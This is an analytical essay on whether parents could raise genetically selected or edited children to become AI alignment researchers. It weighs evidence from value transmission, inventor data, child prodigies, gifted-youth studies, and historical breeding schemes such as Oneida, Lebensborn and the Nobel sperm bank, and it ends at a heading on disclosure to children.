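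Suppose the couple pass on their worry about AI as successfully as parents pass on their political party. If 90% of children in such families know what their parents think and two thirds of those agree, 60% will share the worry. If 1 in 100 of the children who share it then make it their career, 0.6% of all the children will work on alignment. Even if every child shared the worry, that figure would only rise to 1%. Parents who want a researcher therefore have most to gain from making a worried child more likely to choose the career, and research on party and religion is least useful for that step.

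Parents who support a small cause may have an advantage in passing it on to their children. Ojeda and Hatemi cite work by Klaus Boehnke and colleagues, who found that parents passed on their values more strongly when those values were far from the average in their society. When a family's values resemble everyone else's, children would probably pick them up anyway, so their own parents make little difference. Worry about AI was unusual when the plan's supporters began to write about it, but it has become more common since, and a child born in 2027 may hear about the danger from her teachers as well as her parents.

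The best evidence that parents and neighbours can steer children into a narrow technical field comes from patents. *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2017) linked the patents of 1.2 million inventors to tax records, which showed where the inventors grew up and what their parents did. Children whose families moved to an area with many inventors while they were young were more likely to become inventors, and they tended to invent the same kinds of things as the people around them. According to *Nature Versus Nurture*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, Boston residents who grew up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computing, while those from Minneapolis, where many companies make medical devices, were especially likely to patent in that field. The children of people with amplifier patents were more likely to patent an amplifier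 than anything else.

This is more encouraging for alignment researchers who have children than for parents in other fields, such as dentists, because the researchers' children would grow up seeing the work done. Bell and colleagues think role models and personal contacts are the most likely explanations, and a dentist who worries about AI can't easily provide either. A couple who are dentists might influence their child more by moving near a group of alignment researchers than by explaining their fears about AI.

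Moving has a risk, though. Many people who work on alignment live near the companies that build AI, and capabilities researchers outnumber them. If children take up the technical work they see around them, a girl who grows up among AI engineers in San Francisco may well become one. Patents also record only who invented something, so these data don't show whether she would share her neighbours' reasons for doing the work or her parents' reasons for fearing it.

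### Whether high intelligence changes transmission

None of these studies included enhanced people, and none tested directly whether more intelligent children are more or less likely to follow their parents. Higher intelligence could have either effect. A more intelligent child might understand her parents' arguments about AI sooner, but she might also find the flaws in them sooner, and she would have more careers to choose from.

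The Swedish candidates provide a little indirect evidence. Oskarsson and colleagues used military tests to measure the men's cognitive ability. Among men who grew up with their biological parents, those who scored one SD higher were 0.6 percentage points more likely to stand for election. Embryo selection might add 6 IQ points in 2026, or 0.4 SDs, which would correspond to an increase of about a quarter of a percentage point. Having a parent who had stood was associated with an increase of about 5 percentage points. Controlling for ability did not weaken the link between biological parents' and children's candidacies, so politicians' children were not standing simply because they had inherited high intelligence.

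Ability also did not make up for a lack of exposure among the inventors. Children who did well in mathematics early on were much more likely to become inventors. But children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes, and large gaps remained between children with similar mathematics scores. Bell and colleagues call the gifted children who never had the chance to invent "lost Einsteins". An enhanced child whose parents know nobody in alignment could likewise never enter the field.

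## What became of deliberately trained child prodigies

Some parents have organised a whole childhood around producing a genius. Their children are the closest historical match for a boy whose parents fill his afternoons with mathematics so that he will work on AI alignment. Several became very accomplished, but there is much less evidence about whether they did what their parents had in mind.

### John Stuart Mill and his father's cause

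James Mill, a Scottish writer, was the chief ally of Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher who thought laws should aim at the greatest happiness of the greatest number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *James Mill*, in 1806, soon after his son John was born, Mill challenged the husband of a former pupil to "a fair race" in educating their sons, to be decided in twenty years. When John was six, Mill told Bentham that they might leave "a successor worthy of both of us". Of the famous cases, this is the closest to the backup plan, because Mill was training his son for a cause as well as for distinction.

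According to John Stuart Mill's *Autobiography* (1873), he began Greek at three and Latin at seven, and then had to teach Latin to his younger sisters and brothers. His father, who was writing a history of India, taught him at the same table and demanded "much that I could by no possibility have done".

At 15 John Stuart Mill read Bentham and decided to reform the world. In the autumn of 1826, when he was 20, he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he hoped for happened at once. He realised that he would not, compared himself to a ship with "a rudder, but no sail", and fell into a depression that lasted for months.

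Mill thought his education had caused his mental crisis. His teachers had used praise and blame to make him associate pleasure with the public good, but they had also trained him to analyse ideas, and he concluded that this habit wears away any feeling that rests only on association. Parents who want an alignment researcher would face the same difficulty, because the child needs a reason to care and a very analytical mind, and the analytical mind may undermine the reason to care. But Mill was generalising from his own case, and he suspected that many people without such an education had been through something similar.

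A memoir that moved him to tears began his recovery, and Wordsworth's poems helped to complete it. He went back to politics as much a radical and a democrat as before, and he still judged conduct by its effect on happiness. But he gave up his father's theory of government and came to think that cultivating the feelings was as necessary as training the intellect. He and his father still agreed on most political questions of the day, but he kept his new opinions largely to himself because his father might have seen him as "a deserter from his standard".

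John Stuart Mill wrote about his education partly to show how much small children can learn. He never called it a failure, although he recalled growing up "in the absence of love and in the presence of fear". His father, James Mill, had wanted a successor. The son became one and was more eminent than his father, but he rejected part of what he was taught.

### Two boys at Harvard

In the autumn of 1909 Harvard admitted Norbert Wiener, aged 14, as a graduate student and William Sidis, aged 11, as an undergraduate. Hulbert's *Prodigies' Progress* describes how their fathers, both Russian Jewish immigrants, told the public that the boys had started out no different from other bright children and that other parents could get similar results with the right methods.

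Leo Wiener, Harvard's professor of Slavic languages, wanted his son Norbert to excel in scholarship and chose his field for him, first zoology and then, before the first year was over, philosophy. According to a review published by the Mathematical Association of America, Leo assigned a career to each of his children. Norbert took his doctorate at 18 but turned to mathematics only in his twenties. He spent the rest of his career at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

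In *Ex-Prodigy*, Wiener (1953) credited his father with sincerity, brilliance, learning and passion. But he wrote that losing the right to make his own mistakes had delayed his social and moral maturity, and that he had only partly overcome the delay by middle age. He dedicated the book to his wife, under whose tutelage "I first knew freedom".

Leo also had high hopes for educating a younger son, Fritz. Norbert describes Fritz as a rather frail boy of good average ability, and the family argued about his schooling for more than twenty years. Norbert was hardly neutral, since he resented having to look after his brother. But if his account is fair, it is strong evidence against Leo's claim that only the method mattered.

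The psychologist Boris Sidis wanted to show that early teaching can release unused potential in every child, and he taught his son William accordingly. William lectured Harvard's Mathematical Club on the fourth dimension at 11 and graduated from Harvard at 16. He taught briefly at the Rice Institute in Texas, where older students teased him, and then dropped out of law school. In 1919 police arrested him at a socialist march in Boston, and a court sentenced him to 18 months in prison. His parents instead kept him in their sanatorium for a year and then took him to California. He later said they had kidnapped him.

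He eventually got away to New York, where he took low-level accounting jobs and quit if his colleagues learned who he was. Under pseudonyms he wrote about streetcar transfers, highway collisions and the history of Boston. He had told a reporter at 16 that he was "not at all a believer in home life". When *The New Yorker* mocked him in 1937, he sued and lost. He died in 1944, aged 46.

Sidis kept his ability as an adult. Late in his life he did calculations at MIT, and Wiener reports that he was exceptionally quick and competent but would not accept a more responsible job. Wiener blamed Sidis's father, Boris, for much of this. Sidis also chose his own causes, including socialism and later pacifism and limited government.

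### The Polgár sisters

László Polgár, a Hungarian educational psychologist, believed that "geniuses are made, not born", and announced before he had children that he would prove it. He and his wife Klára taught their three daughters at home, with a focus on chess. Susan, the eldest, became women's world champion. Judit, the youngest, reached number eight in the world in 2004 and is still the only woman to have entered the top ten.

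Announcing the experiment in advance makes this case more persuasive than most, because nobody picked the family out after the girls had succeeded. It had no control group, however. The sisters shared their parents' genes as well as their training, so their success cannot show how much either contributed. Their results also differed. The middle sister, Sofia, became an international master, a title below grandmaster, and her highest rating was 2505, against Judit's 2735. Under the formula behind chess ratings, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

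$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-230/400}} \approx 0.79$$

With each at her best, Judit would therefore have been expected to score about 79% of the points against Sofia, even though their childhoods were very similar.

Judit and Susan stayed involved in chess after they stopped competing. Judit started a chess festival in Budapest, and Susan became a trainer and founded a chess institute. Sofia became an artist and teacher. The sisters have mostly spoken well of their upbringing, and Susan has said she took to the game after finding a chess set at home when she was about four.

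László Polgár's goal was unusually easy to meet. He wanted to prove a theory about education, and each chess tournament his daughters won was evidence for it, whatever they thought of the theory. Parents who want their daughter to prevent an AI catastrophe have a harder goal, because they need her to care about preventing one.

### Why the famous cases mislead

Wiener pointed out that the public hears about child prodigies only if they triumph or collapse. A promising boy who becomes a competent teacher is an anticlimax, so nobody writes about him. People also enjoy stories of collapse. In 1924 The Harvard Crimson's *Apologia Pro Sua Vita* mocked the comfort ordinary people took in learning that a former prodigy was earning $23 a week as a clerk.

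Selective publicity can greatly distort how common triumphs and collapses appear. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 trained prodigies, 50 triumph, 50 collapse and 900 have moderately successful careers. If the public hears of 80% of the triumphs and collapses but only 1% of the rest, it knows of 40 triumphs, 40 collapses and 9 ordinary careers. Triumphs then make up about 45% of the cases the public knows of, although only 5% of the group triumphed.

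Wiener's memoir contains a slightly fairer sample, because it lists all five of the very young students he knew at Harvard, counting himself and Sidis. Adolf Berle became a successful lawyer and statesman, as his father had wanted. Roger Sessions became a composer, and a boy named Houghton died of appendicitis at about the time he expected to graduate. Five boys are too few for a percentage, and they had all done well enough to get into Harvard. But the list makes Sidis look less typical than his fame suggests.

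### Gifted children followed for decades

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing children first and then following all of them, as the psychologist Lewis Terman began doing in California in 1921. Teachers nominated their brightest pupils, Terman's staff gave them intelligence tests, and the study eventually enrolled 1,528 children, most with IQs of 140 or more.

By the mid-1950s about 86% of the men had professional, managerial or similar jobs. Most of the others did clerical, sales or skilled work, and a few were farmers or semi-skilled workers. About half of the women were housewives, which reflects the period as much as their abilities. The group included Ancel Keys, who studied diet and heart disease, and Jess Oppenheimer, who produced the television comedy *I Love Lucy*. None of them won a Nobel Prize, but two boys who had scored too low to join, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez,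 later won it in physics. Terman wrote letters of recommendation for some participants, so the results may slightly overstate what they would have achieved without him.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971, is larger and more relevant to alignment. According to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, it follows more than 5,000 people in five groups. Researchers found four of the groups by giving the SAT, a college entrance test, to seventh-graders aged about 12 or 13, because an ordinary school test would have been too easy to separate the very able from the exceptionally able. The fifth group consists of graduate students from leading American science and engineering programmes.

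In 2014, David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell reported on 1,650 people whose mathematical reasoning was in the top 1% at age 13. About four decades later, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies, and 2.4% were attorneys at major firms or organisations. Together, the group had published 7,572 refereed articles and secured 681 patents. These rates are far above the general population's.

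The group also scattered widely across careers. The percentages correspond to about 68 tenured professors, 38 executives and 40 attorneys. The researchers had selected these people for mathematical reasoning alone, yet more of them were prominent attorneys than prominent executives, and over 90% were in none of the three categories. Even the professors worked in many different subjects.

Higher scores go with higher achievement even within the top 1%. *Sustained Attention in Intellectually Gifted Children Assessed Using a Continuous Performance Test* cites a finding that participants earned doctorates at 50 times the general rate, but that figure comes from a group in the top 1 in 10,000. A doctorate can also be in any subject. *What Happened to the Participants of the Math Olympiad 1971?*, a study of a winning Hungarian team, notes that precocious young people differ vastly in their interests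 and drive.

This is good evidence that able children tend to do well, but weaker evidence about training, because both studies selected children by test scores and the children's parents had not necessarily set out to raise a genius.

### Early stars and later ones

In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (December 2025), Güllich, Barth and colleagues reviewed 19 datasets on 34,839 top adult performers in science, music, sport, chess and other fields. They concluded that top young performers and top adult performers are mostly different people. The two groups were nearly 90% different among athletes competing internationally, the world's top ten chess players and top students.

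To get these figures, Güllich and colleagues combined two shares. Let $P$ be the share of early stars who later reach the top, and $R$ the share of top adults who had been early stars. The proportion of people in either group who belong to both is then

$$\frac{1}{1/P + 1/R - 1}$$

Among athletes, 18% of international juniors later competed internationally as adults, and 28% of adult internationals had done so as juniors. About 12% of all the athletes in the two groups therefore belonged to both. This measure of overlap makes groups look very separate. Even if half of the early stars reached the top and half of the top adults had been early stars, the groups would still count as 67% different.

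The problem is worse when the groups differ in size. Güllich and colleagues report that the top 1% of children in cognitive ability and the top 5% of adult earners are 99% different people. But even if every one of those children had become a top earner, they would have made up only a fifth of the top earners, and the groups would still have been 80% different. Salary is also a poor measure of success here, since a brilliant mathematician on a modest income counts as a failure.

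Early success still greatly improves a child's chances, even though most adult internationals were not early stars. The odds of becoming an adult international are about 49 times as high for international juniors as for other young athletes. In a hypothetical group of 100,000 young athletes, 1,000 are international juniors. If 18% of those juniors compete internationally as adults, that makes 180 people. With odds 49 times lower, about 0.44% of the other 99,000 do so, or about 440 people.

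If alignment research works like sport, a sponsor who selected only the most impressive ten-year-olds for training would therefore probably miss most of the people who later became best at it. Parents of a very precocious child can still expect that child to do better than most.

Among people who reach the highest levels, the very best had often been less impressive when young. Chess players ranked in the world's top three peaked 48 rating points higher than those ranked fourth to tenth, but had been rated 62 points lower at age 14. Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry were also slower to gain citations at first than nominees who never won. The best performers had generally practised their main discipline less when young and had tried more disciplines outside it.

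Güllich and colleagues discuss whether this could be a statistical artefact. Comparing only very good performers weakens correlations, and people with extreme scores tend to score closer to average next time. They argue that neither effect would turn a positive link between early and later performance into a negative one. This is a fair answer, but the way people enter a sample can also create a negative link. If early fame helps scientists get Nobel nominations, those nominated without it will have needed better work. The chess comparison has a simpler weakness, which is that it involves only 24 players.

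Nobody randomly assigned these children to narrow or broad training. Laureates may have explored several subjects because they were unusually curious, and that curiosity may have helped them later regardless of what they studied. The review therefore cannot show that drilling a child in mathematics lowers the child's chances of reaching the highest level. Among young people, and among adults below the highest level, those who practice their main discipline more generally perform better. Drilling might well produce a competent alignment researcher, even if it does not produce the rare one who has a decisive new idea.

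One explanation that Güllich and colleagues propose is that people who try several disciplines may be more likely to find one that suits their talents and tastes. Wiener's two false starts fit this idea, although his father chose both. Parents who settle on alignment before their son is born deny him most of this chance to find a good match.

### Achievement, career and purpose

Parents who train a child to work on alignment need three things. The child has to become very good at technical work, stay in the right field and want AI to be safe. Let $a$ be the share of trained children who reach a high level, $f$ the share of those who stay in the field, and $s$ the share of those who stay and also hold the parents' purpose. The share who do what their parents hoped is

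$$a \times f \times s$$

If half the children excel and 40% of those stay in the field, 20% do both. If half of that group share the purpose, the plan succeeds with 10% of the children. If only one in twenty do, it succeeds with 1%. The long studies of gifted children provide good evidence about achievement, some about careers, and almost none about $s$, the fraction who share the purpose. Nobody had given the participants a common purpose and then checked whether they kept it.

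The biographies show that developing a child's ability does not ensure that the child will want to use it. Sidis kept his ability but refused to use it for a career. Hulbert describes a milder example in Lulu, the daughter of the law professor Amy Chua and a gifted violinist. At 13 she told her mother, "Everything you say you do for me is actually for yourself", cut back on the violin and took up tennis.

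Someone can also stay in a field but come to reject what others want from it. Wiener worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. *Norbert Wiener*, a collection of quotations, includes his announcement in *The Atlantic Monthly* in January 1947 that he did not expect to publish any future work that "irresponsible militarists" might use to do damage. If a sponsor had trained him to design weapons, he would still have become an outstanding mathematician, but he would have refused to help the sponsor.

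In most fields, a parent loses little if a child excels without sharing the parent's motives. A chess champion who plays for money wins just as many games. But an excellent AI researcher who doesn't share the parent's concern about safety may well go into capabilities research. For parents who fear AI, training that raises $a$ and $f$ but not $s$ could therefore be worse than no training.

Of these parents, only James Mill trained a child mainly to advance a cause outside the family, so there is only one case to show whether deliberate training can pass on such a cause. His son John lost interest in the cause, then returned to it for reasons of his own. An alignment researcher who had rethought the subject in this way might be more useful than one who simply believed her parents, but her parents could not count on her returning to it.

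## Past schemes to breed talented children

James Mill and László Polgár trained whatever children they had, but others have tried to produce talented children by choosing the parents, usually because they wanted the children for a larger purpose. These breeding schemes are the closest precedents for the backup plan, although none selected or edited embryos.

### Galton's proposal

In an 1865 magazine article, *Hereditary Talent and Character*, the British scientist Francis Galton imagined a country that examined young men and women in every important quality of mind and body, then paid those who did best £5,000 per couple to marry one another. The Queen would give away the brides in Westminster Abbey, and the state would help pay for their children's education. Galton expected the children to become "eminent servants of the State", but his plan did not require them to serve.

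Galton's main evidence was that eminent men tended to have eminent relatives, though family money and connections could explain much of that. He expanded this evidence into a book in 1869 and coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Nobody carried out his plan to breed talented children.

### The Oneida Community

John Humphrey Noyes led the Oneida Community, a Christian commune in New York State whose members shared their property and regarded every man as married to every woman. In 1869 they began a breeding experiment that Noyes called "stirpiculture", from the Latin for stock. The members believed they were breeding a spiritually advanced race that would be a model for later generations (Prince, 2017, *Stirpiculture*). Noyes had read Galton, and also wrongly believed that parents could pass on spiritual progress they had made during their lives.

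Fifty-three women and 38 men pledged in writing to accept Noyes's choice of partners for them. At first he chose mainly by spiritual maturity. In 1875 a committee took over, led by his son Theodore, a doctor, who gave more weight to health. The experiment produced 58 living children by 1879, and the elder Noyes fathered nine of them.

The selection was weak. In 15 months the committee refused only nine of the 51 couples who applied. According to American Heritage's *The Great Oneida Love-in*, Noyes had also agreed to let each man who applied have one child. Breeders estimate the effect of selecting parents with the formula

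$$R = h^2 S$$

where $S$ is how far the chosen parents' average exceeds that of the group they came from, $h^2$ is the share of variation due to genes, and $R$ is the expected gain in the children's average. Suppose the committee had cared only about IQ and had correctly refused the nine lowest couples. If partners' IQs were unrelated, the remaining couples would have averaged about 3.3 points more than all 51. With the 66% that twin studies attribute to genes, their children would have gained about 2 points.

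American Heritage calls the children and their descendants "a very superior group". They were healthy and long-lived, and many did well in business, public service or the arts. But they grew up in a prosperous community with good teachers and a large library. In 1878, Theodore Noyes himself credited their health to good sanitation and a little common sense in choosing their parents.

Prince connects the community's loss of faith with these children growing up, but the dates don't fit well. The community abandoned group marriage in August 1879, when the oldest of them was ten at most. The young people who had lost their faith were older. Several had studied science at Yale, and Theodore, born in 1841, did not believe that Christ was divine. Stirpiculture did contribute to the break-up by making approved couples attached to each other and rejected ones resentful. Local clergy were also campaigning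 against the community, and Noyes had fled to Canada in June 1879 for fear of arrest.

The children therefore grew up without the religious community they had been born to continue. Eighteen of them married one another, but no committee chose the matches, and Noyes never got the second bred generation he wanted. Noyes's son Pierrepont ran the company that inherited the community's workshops and made it a leading producer of silver tableware. Two of the other children, Hilda and George Wallingford Noyes, reported on the experiment at a eugenics congress in 1921. Some of the children evidently took an interest in why they had been born, but they did not found a spiritual race.

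### Lebensborn

Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, founded Lebensborn in Germany in 1935 to increase births that the Nazis considered racially valuable. It ran maternity homes for SS wives and for unmarried women who wanted to give birth discreetly. Both parents had to show "Aryan" ancestry and good hereditary health, and talent hardly mattered. Historians have found no good evidence that the homes arranged matings, although popular accounts describe them as stud farms. The women were normally pregnant when they applied.

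Roughly 8,000 children were born in Lebensborn's German homes. Lebensborn registered about as many in occupied Norway, where the fathers were mostly German soldiers. It also helped find German families for children whom the SS had kidnapped in Poland and elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the same regime forcibly sterilised people and later committed mass murder in the name of Germany's health.

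The Nazi regime fell before any child born in the Lebensborn homes was ten, so none of them grew up to serve it. Many spent years trying to find out who their fathers were. In Norway, neighbours and officials often treated them as the enemy's children, and some grew up in institutions. A group of them took Norway to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2007 that they had complained too late. Their history shows how children can suffer when the state that wanted them disappears, but it isn't evidence about whether anyone can breed for talent.

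### Singapore's Graduate Mothers' Scheme

In August 1983 Singapore's prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, complained in a televised speech that women with degrees were having too few children and that many were not marrying. He believed that intelligence was mostly inherited and feared that the country would run short of able people. The following year his government gave graduate mothers with at least three children larger tax reliefs and gave their children priority in admission to primary schools. It also offered S$10,000 to poor women with little schooling if they agreed to be sterilised after one or two children.

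Many Singaporeans were offended, including graduate women who stood to gain. The ruling party's share of the vote fell from about 78% to 65% in the December 1984 election. Voters had other grievances, notably a proposal to make workers wait longer for their pension savings, but the government dropped the school priority in 1985.

The scheme was too brief to have much effect. Singapore's fertility rate was about 1.6 children per woman in 1984 and 1985, and fell to about 1.4 in 1986. Nobody can identify a group of children born because of the scheme. Lee wrote in his memoirs that 63% of male graduates married other graduates in 1997, up from 38% in 1982. But many more women had degrees by then, so male graduates would have met more of them anyway. A mother's degree was also a poor guide to her genes in a country where many able women had never had the chance to go to university. The government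 relied on other methods to recruit talented people, such as scholarships that oblige recipients to work in public service.

### The Repository for Germinal Choice

The American geneticist Hermann Muller, who won a Nobel Prize in 1946, proposed letting women choose to conceive with the sperm of outstanding men. He wanted sperm banks to hold each donation until long after the donor's death, when people could judge his life fairly. Muller, a socialist, valued fellow feeling and cooperation in a donor as much as intellect.

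Robert Graham, a Californian who had made a fortune from shatterproof plastic lenses, cared more about intelligence. According to *So You Want Your Child to Be a Genius?* (Flint, 2006), Muller convinced him that radiation was damaging humanity's DNA and that sperm from the best men could reverse the damage. Graham also feared that less intelligent people were having too many children. In 1980 he opened the Repository for Germinal Choice, which newspapers called the Nobel Prize sperm bank.

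Three Nobel laureates donated, but none of their sperm produced a child. One of them, William Shockley, an inventor of the transistor, was notorious for his views on race, and the bad publicity scared the others away. Graham then looked for younger men who were athletic and good-looking as well as clever. In CNN's *The Genius Experiment* (2014), a former recruiter recalls driving to the California Institute of Technology with tanks of liquid nitrogen, asking students who the school's genius was, and knocking on that man's office door.

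Graham did a poor job of checking donors' claims. The catalogue listed an IQ of 160 for one popular donor, known as Coral. The journalist David Plotz tracked him down and learned that he had never taken an IQ test and had given the number he thought the bank wanted.

Even if the catalogue had described the donors accurately, the expected gain would have been small. A donor supplies half of a child's genes, so $S$ in the breeders' formula is half the IQ difference between him and the man whose sperm the mother would otherwise have used. Plotz told The Harvard Crimson, in *Shopping for Sperm*, that doctors at the time often used sperm from the nearest medical student. If medical students had an average IQ of 120 and Graham's donors 130 (both figures are guesses), $S$ is 5 and the expected gain is about 3 points. Some estimates of the gain from embryo selection today are roughly the same.

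Intelligence was only one of several things that attracted the mothers, who also asked about height, musical ability and family health. In a May 2001 article for Slate, Plotz described 15 of the children, seven of whom had the same donor, an Olympic gold medallist. The bank's description of him listed his IQ as untested.

### What Plotz found about the children

Plotz found the families by asking in Slate for anyone involved with the bank to contact him. The 15 children, aged 6 to 19, came from nine families. He had communicated directly with only three of them, all teenage boys, and relied on parents for information about the rest. About half a dozen parents said their children had perfect grades. Plotz had no test scores and called his evidence "anecdote, not data".

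By 2005 David Plotz had been in touch with about 30 of the 215 children born through the Nobel sperm bank, he said in WFAE's *Telling the Full Story of 'The Genius Factory'* (2005). Most were above-average students, but some were below average and some had serious health problems. IFLScience's *What Happened to the Children of the Nobel Sperm Bank* quotes his description of a bell curve "slid a bit to the right of average". Plotz thought the smartest teenager he had ever met was a child of Donor Coral, a man who had made up his own IQ.

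Plotz gave most of the credit to the mothers. He said any woman who went to a Nobel Prize sperm bank was determined to have an accomplished child and would have raised one wherever the sperm came from. He may be right about most of them, but he can't show it from his data. He had written in 2001 that nobody could separate the effects of genes and upbringing in these families, and meeting another 15 or so children did not change that.

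The best-known child was Doron Blake, born in August 1982. Slate's *The Nobel Sperm Bank Celebrity* reports that he used a computer at two and was learning algebra in kindergarten. Newspapers gave his IQ as 180, but a tester had guessed that number after Blake, then six, found the test boring and refused to finish it. He won a scholarship to Phillips Exeter, a leading boarding school. Graham sent him books and took him and his mother to dinner.

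At 18 Blake was studying comparative religion, played the sitar, and hoped to return to Exeter to teach. He called the breeding of geniuses "a screwed-up idea" and said that what he liked best about himself was that he cared about people. His mother had not pushed him to study, but she had let reporters follow him since birth, and he estimated that he had given 100 interviews. He thought he might have been drawn to mathematics and science if he had not been known as a mathematical genius. Publicity about why he was conceived may have driven him away from the work Graham had hoped he would do.

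Another boy, whom Plotz called Tom, learned at 15 that he had been conceived with sperm from the bank. The Center for Bioethics and Culture's *A Eugenicist Engineered Me to Be a Genius Baby* (2020) identifies him as Nick Isel. He did very well at school, became a father at 17 and went straight to work. When CNN met him, he was 29 and repairing roofs. He had found other jobs hard to get after he was convicted of growing cannabis, which he had been breeding selectively.

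Isel told CNN that he felt a responsibility to use his gifts and make the world better for his children. He took up a different cause from Graham's, petitioning the Food and Drug Administration in 2016 to ban anonymous sperm donation. He explained in NPO Doc's *Are we going to create superhumans?* that his donor turned out to have schizophrenia, which the sperm bank had not checked for. The illness also ran in Isel's mother's family, and he had inherited it.

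CNN also interviewed a family with three children from the bank. The eldest became an opera singer, and her sister got mostly straight A's and studied ballet, piano and art. Their brother is on the autism spectrum, and their mother said that parents have only so much control over genetics.

Slate judged the bank against three aims that Graham had at different times. He wanted to prove that genes control intelligence, but Slate found the bank useless as an experiment. Later he hoped to create a group of leaders and elite scientists, but in 2001 the children were too young for anyone to know whether he had. In old age he described the bank as a service to couples who needed a donor to have children, and it succeeded at this. Plotz told WNYC Studios, in *Seminal Influence*, that the children were "not going to collectively save humanity". They are now roughly 27 to 44, and no researcher seems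 to have followed them up.

### Yao Ming's parents

Yao Ming, the Chinese basketball star, is about 2.29 metres tall. His parents, who are roughly 2.01 and 1.91 metres tall, both played basketball at a high level, and his mother captained the national team. In *Operation Yao Ming* (2005), the journalist Brook Larmer reported that sports officials had encouraged the couple to marry in the hope of a tall child. Larmer relied heavily on what people in Chinese basketball recalled after Yao had become famous.

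Officials could plausibly have encouraged the marriage, since the state ran the teams and had great influence over players' lives. But two very tall people who spend their days among basketball players might well marry without encouragement. A single couple also does not amount to a breeding programme, and nobody has counted the tall couples whose children never became players.

Even if officials did arrange the match, they could not have expected a son of Yao's height. His parents were both about 32 centimetres taller than the average Chinese person of their sex. If genes account for 80% of the variation in height, the breeders' formula predicts a son about 25 centimetres taller than the average man, or roughly 1.95 metres. Yao is 34 centimetres taller than that, because of luck or rare genes that the formula does not capture.

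Yao became what the officials supposedly wanted, a star of the national team and then of the NBA. But he entered a state sports school at about nine, and any boy that tall would have attracted coaches. The sports system probably did more to make him a basketball player than his parents' marriage did.

### Producing talent and directing it

A scheme to breed talented children can fail because the children are no more talented than others, or because the talented ones grow up to do something other than the work planned for them. Past schemes provide poor evidence about either problem.

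To find out whether Graham's donors made any difference, researchers would have needed to compare the children with those of similar mothers who had used ordinary donors. Graham could have arranged this. His former recruiter told CNN that the bank never had enough sperm, so he could have drawn lots among the applicants and tested both groups of children later. Flint suggests another method, which is to look for similarities in IQ among children who share a donor but grow up in different homes. Half-siblings share about a quarter of the genes that vary between people, so if $h^2$ is 0.66, their IQs should have a correlation of about

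$$\frac{0.66}{4} \approx 0.17$$

With 215 children, this could have given a rough estimate of genetic influence, but nobody tested them.

The absence of a famous scientist is also uninformative because the numbers are so small. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 ordinary children became an outstanding scientist, and that Graham had made this ten times as likely. About two of the 215 children would then be outstanding scientists, and there would be a 74% chance that neither was among the 30 Plotz reached. Plotz would therefore probably have found no such scientist whether the bank had no effect on talent or a very large one.

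The evidence about what the children chose to do is slightly more useful, because it comes from what people said about their own lives. Noyes wanted believers and raised the children communally to get them. Graham wanted scientists and leaders, but apart from encouraging Blake he left the children alone, assuming that intelligent people would take on important problems. In this respect his bank is the closest precedent for Benson-Tilsen's plan, which also lets people choose. The few children whose adult work is public chose music, roofing and a campaign against the industry that had produced them. These few may not be typical, because reporters prefer surprising stories, but there is no sign that any of the children adopted Graham's worry about genetic decline.

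None of the schemes lasted until the children grew up. Oneida's broke up when the oldest child was about ten, and the Nazi regime fell when the oldest Lebensborn child was about eight. Graham died in 1997, when the oldest child from his sperm bank was about 15, and the bank closed two years later. A plan that needs at least 20 years from each child has to continue even if its founders lose interest, run out of money or die.

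### How present proposals differ

All of these schemes judged parents by observable traits such as piety, ancestry, degrees or height. Embryo selection instead relies on genetic differences between siblings, though its expected gain is also only a few IQ points. If editing hundreds of genes produced the 50-point gain that GeneSmith and kman project, past breeding schemes would be a poor guide to how talented the children would be.

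According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of "liberal" eugenics say that the new practices differ from the old ones because parents choose freely, according to their own values, and the state does not decide who should reproduce. They also claim to have better science. The new practices differ enormously from those of Nazi Germany, and clearly from those of Singapore, where the government rewarded some mothers and paid others to stop having children.

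The women of Oneida may have consented under pressure. They signed away any "rights or personal feelings" about childbearing that might hinder Noyes, who had the final word on most things in the community. Mary Jones and Victor Hawley begged for permission to have a child together, but the committee refused. They left in 1877, after Jones had lost a baby by another man. Parents who buy embryo selection today can choose their own partner and ignore the scores, but their children have no more say than the children of Oneida had.

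But Graham's bank was also private and voluntary, so private choice does not distinguish the backup plan from it. Graham feared for humanity's future, while most of his customers wanted a healthy and able child. Benson-Tilsen's motivational firewall, which reflects his distrust of collective goals for reproduction, is meant to separate the planners' motives from the parents' in the same way. If it works, most enhanced children would grow up in homes where nobody chose their genes because of AI, and where nobody might ever suggest that they work on it.

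## Telling children that their genes were selected or edited

Doron Blake grew up knowing that he came from the Nobel sperm bank, and newspapers reported it. Nick Isel was 15 when he learned that he came from the same sperm bank. Parents of enhanced children will also have to decide what to say and when. They may have three things to disclose: that the child came from IVF, that someone selected or edited the child's genes, and that the parents hoped the child would work on AI alignment.

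Learning about the IVF probably matters least. A girl who learns that doctors fertilised her mother's egg in a dish still has the same parents, and the news gives her no reason to prefer one career to another. She might trust her parents less if they had hidden it.

A girl who learns that her parents chose her embryo for its predicted IQ may wonder how much of her success at school is her own, or feel that she ought to do something impressive with her talent. A boy with edited genes can also imagine himself without the edits, and he may need to know about them for medical reasons.

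If parents selected or edited their daughter's genes in the hope that she would work on alignment, telling her so can affect both her choice of career and her sense of why they wanted her. If they tell her at 17, when she is applying to study music, she may feel that she is letting them down. She may also start to wonder whether that hope was why they were so keen for her to join the mathematics club.

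Parents can tell children only part of how they were conceived. *Disclosure of sperm donation* describes "partial disclosure", in which parents tell children about the clinic but not the donor. Parents of a selected child could just as easily describe the IVF but not the scores used to select the embryo.

### Evidence from donor conception

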